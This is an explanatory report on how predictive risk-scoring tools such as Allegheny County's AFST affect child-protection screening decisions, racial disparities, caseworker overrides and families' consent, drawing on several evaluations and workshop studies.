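Most agencies that adopt a risk model start using it for everyone at once, which leaves no unscored families for comparison. Researchers must instead compare decisions from before and after the change, and anything else that changed then can look like an effect of the tool. But these studies cover many more families than the randomised trials, including enough Black families to measure racial gaps properly. They also cover Allegheny County, where a high score triggers a default decision.

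### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a county screens in these shares of its referrals:

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals involving Black children | 50% | 49% | −1 point |
| Referrals involving white children | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 7 points | −3 points |

The method subtracts one group's change from the other's, which gives −1 − 2 = −3 points. If a new state law had also raised both rates by five points, the result would be the same, because the law's effect cancels out. The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. If the gap was closing anyway, the method wrongly attributes that change to the tool.

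Researchers can use referrals that the tool cannot affect as a comparison group. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate alleged abuse whatever the score. If the racial gap in removals fell by 3 points for general protective referrals and by 1 point for abuse referrals, researchers would attribute only 2 points of the drop to the tool. This method doesn't work for screening decisions, because the county screens in every abuse referral.

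### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 79,725 general protective referrals the county received between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the AFST, caseworkers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if it named a Black child. The gap fell by 3.3 points, or just under a third, after the county introduced the tool.

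Some of the original gap reflected differences in the allegations, the children's ages and who had called. Among referrals that matched on these points and had the same score, a gap of 6.4 points fell by 3.1. The researchers calculated scores for the older referrals afterwards, using the tool's third version. The gap fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where it started at 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. The county's default covers most of these referrals, so the default may have narrowed the gap more than the scores did.

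Overall, the gap narrowed because caseworkers screened in a smaller share of referrals involving Black children. In the simplest comparison, the screen-in rate fell by about 4 percentage points for these referrals and by less than 1 point for the others. Among the highest-scoring referrals, however, caseworkers screened in a larger share of those involving white children than before. Year by year, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded, and only the narrowing at high scores persisted.

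Referrals involving Black children were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months. Using abuse referrals as the comparison, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the removal gap by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. This estimate is less certain than the screening result, as its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families they visit.

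### Separating warranted from unwarranted gaps

A racial gap in screening could reflect a real difference in danger, so the researchers also estimated the unwarranted disparity, which is the difference in screening between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measured that potential by whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home.

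Nobody can observe whether the children whom the county investigated would have been placed within six months without an investigation. Suppose caseworkers screen in 500 of 1,000 referrals, and 15 of the 500 they screen out lead to placement within six months. If 60 of the screened-in referrals would also have led to placement without an investigation, there were 75 dangerous cases, and caseworkers screened in 80 percent of them. They also screened in 440 of the 925 safe cases, or 48 percent. If the unknown number is 100 instead of 60, the rates are 87 and 45 percent. Researchers calculate both rates for each racial group, then compare the groups separately on dangerous and safe cases.

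When an agency assigns calls to caseworkers at random, researchers can estimate the unknown number from the most lenient caseworkers, who investigate few of their cases. Allegheny's assignments don't appear to be random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could give only a range. The unwarranted gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points after it.

They adapted this method from work by Jason Baron and colleagues, who found that in Michigan, calls involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to placement than calls involving white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Placement is therefore a doubtful measure of danger. If courts remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, using placement as the measure will make part of an unjust racial gap look warranted.

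Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removals may be biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed that bias. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the gap shrank, but a weaker one of their estimate of how much unwarranted disparity remains.

They also use removals to argue that decisions improved for both white and Black children. They count a false negative when caseworkers screen out a referral and a child on it enters care within six months. These cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. Under this definition, a referral counts as correctly screened out even if a child on it continued to be hurt and nobody noticed.

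False negatives will also fall if removals become rarer for some other reason, and there are signs that removals did become rarer. Among abuse referrals, where the tool plays no part in screening, the share leading to removal within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for white children and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black children. In the tool's favour, false negatives fell only among high-scoring referrals, which the default was meant to catch. But more high-scoring families also went through an investigation that didn't lead to a removal, although some may have received help.

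### Gains that faded

Allegheny County also commissioned *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) from two Stanford researchers. The evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within two months.

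Accuracy rose when the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded over time. The gain faded faster for Black children, leaving no significant overall improvement for them. Decisions to screen out became slightly less accurate, with more children referred again within two months. Most of that decline was among children aged four to six, and the county had just stopped requiring a home visit before screening out children of that age.

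The evaluation found no significant change in how consistent caseworkers were with one another, though it could compare only 11. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 and found that racial gaps varied less between caseworkers after the tool came into use. But they included caseworkers with as few as 20 referrals in each period, so some of the individual gaps must be largely due to chance.

Allegheny County's press release *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) announced better accuracy and smaller racial disparities. The developers' research centre specified that the disparities were in case openings (Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation*, 2019). The smaller disparities and the uneven gain in accuracy may be the same result. Accuracy depended largely on whether the agency opened a case, so a bigger gain for white children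 would bring their rate of case openings closer to that of Black children. The county's claim of a smaller disparity would then be true even though the tool had improved decisions less for Black children.

The evaluation also gives a reason to doubt that the tool narrowed the screening gap. Before the tool was introduced, caseworkers had been screening in a shrinking share of children, and the share was falling fastest for Black children. The tool largely halted the decline. Suppose the racial gap was 12, 11 and 10 points in the three years before a tool and 9 points in each of the three years after. The average gap would have fallen from 11 points to 9, but if the earlier trend had continued without the tool, the gap would have fallen further, to 9, 8 and 7. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at a longer period and found no consistent earlier trend in the gap, so the conclusion may depend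 on when the comparison starts.

The studies also disagree about what else changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in screening or investigation connected with the tool's introduction. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several, including new rules on home visits for home-schooled children and for families with four uninvestigated referrals in two years. Caseworkers, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also began recommending decisions. The results therefore describe the combined effect of the tool and these policies.

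In the second phase of their evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021, when staff used a later version. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* summarises the findings. The share of general protective referrals that caseworkers screened in rose by 2 percentage points, and they investigated more high-risk children and fewer low-risk ones. Repeat referrals fell, except among the highest-risk children, but rose for abuse referrals. The agency opened 20 percent fewer cases after an investigation, but it also opened 18 percent fewer for abuse referrals, so the tool was probably not the main cause. About a year of the later period fell during the pandemic, so all these comparisons are less reliable.

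The county saw "striking alignment" between this evaluation, an earlier draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2023), and the Larimer trial. It reported that the racial gap in removals had disappeared and that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. It also cited the draft's estimate that the tool had closed 73 percent of the gap in removals; the published paper's estimate is 48 percent. The draft's abstract claimed smaller gaps in case openings too, but the published abstract omits this.

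### Results from other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan studied about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023 in a county that could show scores only in morning sessions. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average scores were the same. This comparison resembles an experiment, but they could not tell morning sessions from afternoon ones before the tool arrived, because the timestamps were unreliable. The study therefore has no data for the "before" column of the table above, and nobody knows whether morning teams had always been stricter.

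The main analysis uses only 6,845 records and compares cases by whether staff used the tool. In the second-lowest of five risk bands, the share of children screened in was 9 to 14 percentage points lower when staff used it, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. However, staff chose when to consult the score and may have done so for particular kinds of case. The effects faded even as staff used the tool more often.

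A test of how the tool displayed its scores is more convincing. The screen showed each score in a colour, so the researchers compared referrals just below and just above each colour boundary, where the predicted risk was almost the same. Staff were more likely to screen a referral in and to order a formal investigation when its score crossed from orange to red, but most other boundaries had no effect.

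*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examines risk scores given at a later stage, to investigators rather than hotline staff. It covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. Most of these counties used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags a child whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year is above 50 percent. A flag usually leads to a closer review by the caseworker and a supervisor.

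Eiermann matched each investigation from the year after a county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. The share in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Since investigators confirm about one case in five, that is a relative drop of roughly 4 percent. The share fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children and 0.8 points for Black children, with no clear change for white children.

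These racial differences are fragile. When Eiermann left out the months closest to each tool's introduction, the effect for Black children disappeared. The effect for Hispanic children remained, but their confirmation rate had risen by 1.3 points a year earlier, so the later fall may have been a return to normal.

Eiermann estimated children's risk separately because the companies' scores were not available. Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest estimated risk. These children were 2.2 times as likely as those in the lowest-risk tenth to come from families on public assistance. The tools may therefore have shifted attention away from minority families and towards poor ones. The study cannot show whether investigators found more real maltreatment in those homes or only looked harder.

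A main purpose of these tools is to prevent repeated maltreatment, but Eiermann found no sign that they did. Confirmed cases within the following year rose by 1.3 points. Eiermann found the same rise after rerunning the analysis as if the tools had been introduced a year earlier, so the tools probably didn't cause it.

Eiermann reports that Parker and colleagues (2022), who studied Rapid Safety Feedback in several counties of one state, also found no reduction in repeat cases. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the tool increased investigations of poorer families in some of those counties, while disparities shrank in others. If the same software can have opposite effects in neighbouring counties, how each office uses it probably matters a great deal.

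### Who evaluates the tools

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from people who helped build the tools. Allegheny County hired Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein to create the AFST and still works with them on other projects. Both disclose an interest in Social Data Analytics Ltd, a consulting company. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon sessions. The model in the county studied has the same number of training records and predictors as the one Vaithianathan's team built for Douglas County.

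An evaluator has to choose a starting year, a comparison group and a definition of error, and several choices can be defensible. Even an honest evaluator may be drawn to the choices that make the tool look better if their reputation and income are tied to it.

The developers can fairly point out that they disclosed their interests, that a journal reviewed the Allegheny paper, and that other researchers can ask the county for the same records. The paper also reports findings that don't help their case, including the rebound in the overall gap and the unwarranted disparity that remains.

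According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), Stanford won the contract to evaluate the tool through a competitive process. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had no part in building the tool, but they were less independent of the county, which hired them and used money from the same group of foundations to pay for both the tool's development and its evaluation. Eiermann had no apparent connection with the tools in the 121 counties.

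Much of the disappointing evidence comes from these outside researchers, including the findings that accuracy faded, consistency did not change and repeat maltreatment did not fall. But they also found some narrowing of racial gaps, and the Stanford estimate for removals was more favourable than the developers'. The developers' involvement is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the finding that gaps narrowed. An outside team could better test that finding by repeating the Allegheny analysis with different starting years.

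### Why an audit and a comparison can disagree

The ACLU's audit found that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) would have labelled Black households high risk more often than other households. Rittenhouse and colleagues found smaller racial gaps after the county adopted the tool. Both findings can be right, because the audit examined the model's output, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measured a change in what caseworkers did.

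In a hypothetical county with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white families, a model gives high scores to 300 Black families and 200 white ones. Before the county adopts the model, caseworkers investigate Black families more often than white families with the same score. Afterwards, they investigate 80 percent of high-scoring families and 30 percent of the rest, regardless of race.

| | Black families | White families | Gap |
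|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 300 | 200 | 10 points |
| Investigated before | 70% of 300 + 40% of 700 = 490 | 60% of 200 + 30% of 800 = 360 | 13 points |
| Investigated after | 80% of 300 + 30% of 700 = 450 | 80% of 200 + 30% of 800 = 400 | 5 points |

An auditor would find the same 10-point difference in scores before and after the change. The gap in investigations falls from 13 points to 5 because caseworkers have stopped treating families with equal scores differently. The remaining 5 points come entirely from the difference in scores. If Black families score higher because of heavier policing or needless past investigations, those 5 points are unjust, and the before-and-after comparison will not reveal this.

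The comparison with human-only decisions is more useful for a county choosing between a tool and its old practice, because a biased model may still be an improvement on more biased staff. But none of these studies tested the county's other options, such as showing a separate score for each child or dropping old jail records from the model. They also don't show what the tool would do without caseworkers, who by one account narrow the gaps in its recommendations.

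No screening tool can change who gets reported. Black people make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of referrals there involve a Black child.

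## How caseworkers use and override the score

A caseworker can go wrong by trusting a risk score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. At a hotline, it could lead staff to screen out a child in danger because the score was low (an error of omission) or to investigate a safe home because the score was high (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system's advice, often after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than people do. Some overrides come from aversion and others from good judgement, so an agency can't judge from the number of overrides alone whether its staff are using a tool well.

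### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

A fault in the AFST created an accidental test of how Allegheny County's caseworkers used its scores. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some of the live database queries that fed it returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the model could score a parent with several earlier referrals as if they had none. Hotline staff did not know about the fault, which the county fixed only in February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and more were too low than too high.

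Caseworkers could still look up the correct history in the county's database. Researchers could later calculate each referral's correct score, and they also knew the displayed score and the decision. If caseworkers had simply followed the displayed score, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not that score was correct.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared caseworkers' decisions with the displayed and correct scores for 11,802 referrals on which staff had discretion. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the others. They screened in 66 percent of all referrals that carried the label making investigation the default, and 57 percent of those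 that carried it by mistake.

Staff paid some attention to the tool. Among referrals that should have carried the label, the share they screened in rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterward, while the share of all referrals screened in stayed at about 45 percent. Caseworkers screened in about the same share of these referrals no matter how low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

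Caseworkers also seem to have been right about many of the families whose scores were too low. Among the investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score and in 15 percent of the rest.

A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds the caveat that the errors were not random, since the researchers could partly predict from other case data which scores would be wrong. A family with no history had no figures for the fault to erase, so a score that was much too low probably belonged to a family with a long record. Caseworkers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score, and may just have read the record and decided as they would have before the tool existed.

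Scores that were too high proved harder to correct than scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same displayed score, allowing for the allegations and other details. An underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points, but an overestimated one lowered it by less than 4. Staff may find it easier to spot a warning sign the score missed than to be sure there is nothing to worry about. They may also be more afraid of missing a child in danger than of making a needless visit. The later analysis by De-Arteaga's team found weak evidence that mistaken labels led to extra investigations, but only 41 referrals had one, so this could be chance.

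In all of these comparisons, the "correct" score is the one the model would have given with the right data. The fault therefore shows that caseworkers could make up for information the model had lost, but not whether they know when a properly working model is wrong about a family.

### Caseworkers compared with the tool acting alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if decisions had been based on AFST scores alone. It takes discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 and treats those with corrected scores of 15 or above as investigated and the rest as screened out.

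| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Simulated tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Caseworkers departed from the rule in both directions. They screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children against the rule and screened in 13.1 percent against it. For white children, the figures were 17.6 and 19.5 percent. (Cheng and colleagues print the last figure as 29.5, but their own totals give 19.5.)

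The county never meant the AFST to run alone and says it never lets the tool fully automate a decision. The 20-point gap therefore describes a policy that nobody has adopted, although some critics fear that a county short of money might adopt it one day. The gap also depends on the threshold used. A threshold of 15 gave the second-largest gap of all the thresholds from 10 upwards, though caseworkers had a smaller gap than the tool at each of them.

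The simulation is good evidence against handing the decision to the model, but it doesn't show that the model helped. The first and last rows of the table are more relevant to that question, though other changes at the agency could explain the small difference between them. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares Black children with all others and finds a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool's introduction, compared with 15 points for the tool alone. On that analysis, caseworkers kept the tool from widening the gap but did not use it to narrow the gap.

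Cheng and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the caseworkers and the simulated tool. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a decision to screen out as right if neither happened. The tool was right for 51.0 percent of children and the caseworkers for 46.5 percent.

Caseworkers departed from the rule for about 36 in every 100 children. The only choices were to investigate or not, so each departure either corrected an error or introduced one. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points, so about 16 of the 36 departures must have been corrections and about 20 mistakes. Not all the departures were overrides in practice, because staff took a score of 10 to 14 as no recommendation either way.

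By this measure, caseworkers were wrong slightly more often than right when they disagreed with the rule, but it is a poor way to judge them. The actual decision affected what happened later, since only an agency involved with a family can remove a child. Staff were also trying to judge whether children were in immediate danger. When the researchers observed and interviewed 13 hotline caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021, they found that staff asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and whether the children had sheets on their beds. The researchers point out that a child with no food at home would starve in less than two years.

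### What caseworkers know about the tool

Some of the overrides that Cheng and colleagues saw rested on facts the model could not take into account. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral for a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody for an offence and an investigation would serve no purpose. The score may well have been an accurate forecast for a family with that history, but it was not a reason to investigate. Another caseworker wanted to investigate a family with a score of 11 after a friend reported the mother of four for drug use and neglect. Some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and some had serious dental problems. The caseworker said that one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough.

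Grimon and Mills describe a legal version of the same problem in Colorado. A model that ignores the new allegation will probably give a high score to a child with a long history, but the county should investigate only if that allegation would count as abuse or neglect under state law.

Other overrides are based on guesses about the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, examines how Allegheny's hotline staff decide how far to rely on it. Their companion paper, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), summarises the results. Staff felt that the county had given them little training or information about how the model works. They disagreed with some of its aims, and pressure from the organisation affected how much they relied on the score.

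People who don't know how a model works will form theories about it. In the 2021 interviews, one caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the score ignores the allegation, and another said that being on welfare raises the score. Both claims fit the first version of the AFST better than the version they were using, which factors in the type of allegation and no longer uses benefit records. These caseworkers may have been correcting for faults the developers had already addressed.

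Their suspicions had some basis, though. The model's inputs include the type of allegation but not the details, so it can score a frightening account and a trivial one alike. One supervisor also pointed out that poverty can raise a score indirectly, through records such as those of public mental health treatment.

Allegheny's supervisors must record a reason for overriding the default, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, but they often disagree anyway. In studies by De-Arteaga's team, Cheng and colleagues, and Cheng and Chouldechova, staff screened out between 21 and 37 percent of the cases carrying the label. The studies cover overlapping periods, so the range probably reflects differences in how the researchers selected and counted cases.

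### Explaining the score away in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of what staff said while making decisions in Douglas County, Colorado. The county filmed 52 of its team meetings during the randomised trial, and 41 of the recordings were usable. These cover 207 referrals, some of which were randomly assigned to teams that could see the score. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral.

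The teams discussed each case before they looked at the score, and some made a game of guessing it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and stuck with it after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad".

When the score matched the team's view, staff said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. Staff had little use for scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of placement at each score. A team could have decided what chance was high enough to justify an investigation, but nobody in the transcripts discussed those percentages.

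When staff disagreed with the score, they usually looked for something wrong with it. One team wanted to screen out a neglect referral with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the boy did not seem malnourished and had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". Another team dismissed a 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Some of the reasons staff gave were good, such as that a social worker was already helping the family. But several caseworkers mistakenly assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, when the Douglas model doesn't use them.

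The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the child's cuts more seriously, since nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. One caseworker was uncomfortable doing so after seeing a score of 20, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to look into the new allegation as well.

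Across the scored referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision. But the sample was small, and the estimate is compatible with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The finding is also limited because staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new to them.

The transcripts do not suggest hostility to the tool, and Eiermann and colleagues found no organised resistance or fear that it threatened anyone's authority. But the teams tested a score only when they disliked it, so even an excellent model would rarely have changed their minds. This may be partly because they formed their own view before seeing the score, which protects a team against automation bias but gives its members a position to defend. In Larimer County, where access to the score may have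 reduced children's injuries, teams saw it soon after hearing the allegation.

### New staff and experienced staff

Many of the caseworkers who corrected Allegheny's faulty scores had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga's team wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using 28,736 referrals that 76 hotline staff handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 of the staff as senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. Another 16 had started after the tool arrived and handled at least 300 referrals. The other 49 were mostly temporary.

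Newer staff followed the score more closely than senior staff did. With the details of the referral held constant, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for newer staff and 0.8 for senior staff. Between scores of 1 and 20, that adds up to about 21 percentage points for newer staff and 15 for senior staff.

Senior staff were also more likely than newer staff to screen in a referral at every score. According to the model's estimates, the gap was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1, where the tool predicts little risk, and narrowed to about 4 points at a score of 20. A senior caseworker may hear something worrying in a low-scoring call that a new colleague misses, or may be quicker to send an investigator. Supervisors also said that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference.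 Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of harm to the children, so they could not say which group made better decisions.

In the study, newer staff compensated for the faulty scores just as well as senior staff did, which suggests that keeping a tool in check doesn't require long experience. An underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for senior staff and 15 for newer staff.

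If all the senior staff left, the most visible effect might be fewer investigations. Senior staff handled 11,680 of the referrals, with an average score of about 13. At that score, newer staff were roughly 6 percentage points less likely to investigate. If newer staff had handled those referrals and decided as they usually do, the county would have carried out about 700 fewer investigations over three years. This assumes that the difference comes from the staff and not from the cases they received.

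An office could also slowly lose the ability to decide without a score, which is harder to measure. New staff at the hotline learned alongside people who could assess a family's file without one. Cheng and colleagues watched caseworkers call over their cubicle walls for a second opinion, correct one another's records and recognise families from earlier calls. If everyone in an office had always worked with a score, nobody would have practised deciding without it, and a new fault in the tool might go unnoticed for longer.

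### When an override corrects a mistake

To improve a decision by overriding the score, a caseworker usually needs relevant information that the model lacks, such as the fact that the child is already in custody. A theory about how the model works is a much weaker reason to override, particularly when the county has changed the model since the caseworker learned about it.

Staff also need time to find that information. Allegheny's caseworkers spent 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call and could search the full database. Studies of other work, including flying aircraft, have found that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complex. A county that used a score to justify cutting that time would make its staff less able to catch the tool's mistakes.

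If the AFST had shown staff the figures it used for each score, someone might have noticed the zeros. But staff might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, which had allowed them to correct for the fault. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept a system's errors.

Caseworkers also need to be free to disagree with the score, and a rule permitting overrides is not enough to ensure this. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a referral "because of the score". If staff expect to be held accountable for every override but never for following the score, following it is safer for them, whatever they think of the case.

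Finally, caseworkers need to find out whether their decisions were right. Allegheny's hotline staff pass a screened-in referral to another caseworker and file a screened-out one, so they rarely learn from their own work what happened to the child. Kawakami and colleagues showed 12 of them ideas for redesigning the tool, and the staff strongly favoured those that offered more understanding, control and feedback. Even good feedback would be incomplete, because a screened-out family that nobody reports again may be doing well, or the child may be suffering without anyone knowing.

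Discretion to override an algorithm can let prejudice in. Cheng and Chouldechova describe Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky. The algorithm's default was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population were also more willing to follow the default for low-risk defendants. The racial gap in bail decisions grew, although the default was the same for both groups.

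Researchers have not found that pattern in Allegheny County. In the later analysis by De-Arteaga's team, caseworkers responded to the scores similarly regardless of the children's race. But at the same score, they were more likely to investigate Black children, both before and after the tool was introduced. Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for more details of each referral and found no remaining racial gap. Their method would miss any bias in those details, such as when a caller describes a Black family's ordinary strictness as abuse.

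Some caseworkers try to correct for such callers. Five of the caseworkers Cheng and colleagues interviewed said they consider a family's race to allow for prejudice in reporting, and one said many reports about Black families are "bogus". An override made for this reason could spare a family a needless investigation, or it could leave a Black child without help that a white child would have received. To find out which happens more often, the county would have to record the reason for each override and later compare the children's injuries in hospital records.

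## What families say, and whether they can refuse

Caseworkers can read, question and override a risk score, but the parents and children it describes usually don't see it. Researchers have asked people with experience of child protection what they think of predictive risk models, mostly in small workshops. The workshops provide better evidence of why people object to the models than of how many people object.

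### What people said in workshops

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency staff and service providers. The project covered New Zealand and the United States, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*. The researchers found that people were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them, and suggested more transparency and better communication. Two of the researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped develop the AFST.

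Being open with families about a model may also make them uncomfortable. Slides by Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, describe reactions to offering young mothers support such as home visits. Participants approved of the visits but were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. Telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care sounded like a threat. An agency could avoid this by offering the visit without mentioning the model, but a mother who accepted would not know why the agency had picked her.

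*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops about whether agencies should use these models at all. The researchers worked independently of any agency, and they point out that the earlier team worked with one and asked about particular design choices. They found their 35 participants through contacts in child welfare, schools of social work and an organisation for affected parents. Fourteen were parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or trained in child social work; some were both. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Ten of the 14 parents worked in parent advocacy or training, so they had probably thought about the system more critically than most parents who are investigated.

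Of 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

Parents and caseworkers said that agencies punish families who need help. One caseworker compared the $300 to $400 a month that a mother on welfare receives in California with the $1,000 or more that foster parents receive in the caseworker's county. A mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. She expected that parents would have to "fight this computer system" as well as the agency. Another parent thought it unfair that neighbours' cases could count against a family. A former foster child who now runs a private agency argued that six open cases show that the system failed to help six times, and are not evidence about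 the family.

Many participants still wanted researchers to use the data to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services, and to help parents disprove false claims about themselves. Two suggested a tool that would show teachers and others who must report suspected maltreatment when to call a support service instead of the hotline. Others wanted money, childcare or housing for families, or better-paid jobs in the areas with the most cases.

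Participants disagreed about using risk models to decide who gets help first. Some liked the idea, but others feared it would bring more families under surveillance, because "people can't ask for help without a report". If agencies kept the models, participants wanted strict limits on reusing the data, regular tests for racial bias and more attention to families' strengths. A few thought a model with better data could reduce caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

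In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that these concerns "did not appear justified". It noted that participants had not seen evidence of tools narrowing racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. That evidence is relevant to the fear that models make discrimination worse, but it doesn't address the complaint of the mother who asked for help and lost her child, which was about what happens to families once an agency is involved.

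Allegheny County's own consultation had drawn a more favourable response. Four months after the AFST's launch, consultants interviewed people outside the agency and found them positive, the county reports. But the interviewees came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court, and included no parents speaking for themselves.

Young people are largely missing too. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and their participants included only one former foster child and one adoptee. In *Young people's experiences, perceptions and hopes over the use of AI*, a dissertation project, Salsinha sets out to ask young people who have been in care about AI in British social care.

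Some evidence comes from health care. In *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’*, young people in Britain thought tools for predicting depression and anxiety could help them understand themselves and seek help, but they worried about accuracy, privacy and losing control. *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* found general enthusiasm for models of suicide risk. Patients and caregivers also wanted clinicians to talk with them, because risk changes over time. This support may not carry over to child protection, where a high score could lead to a child's removal from home.

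### Four things people call consent

People who say that families should consent to scoring may mean any of four things. They may mean that the agency should tell families a score exists, get their permission before using their records, let them opt out, or let them see and contest their scores.

Families scored by the AFST get little beyond public information about the tool. Allegheny County has published its methods and held three open meetings, but it doesn't appear to tell individual families that it has scored them. Many would not know to ask, because families an agency screens out often never learn that anyone reported them. The county screened out 52 percent of general protective reports between April 2010 and May 2016, although staff visited some of those homes before deciding.

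The county doesn't ask families for permission, and they have no practical way to refuse, because staff must generate a score before finalising a decision. About one referral in ten had no score in April 2017, but only because the county held too little data on the people involved.

Families can't see the score, which the county restricts to hotline staff and their supervisors. Parents can dispute an investigator's findings and oppose a removal in court, but by then the score has already had its effect. Staff can report a score that looks wrong, but families have no equivalent way to do so, even though they know their own histories best.

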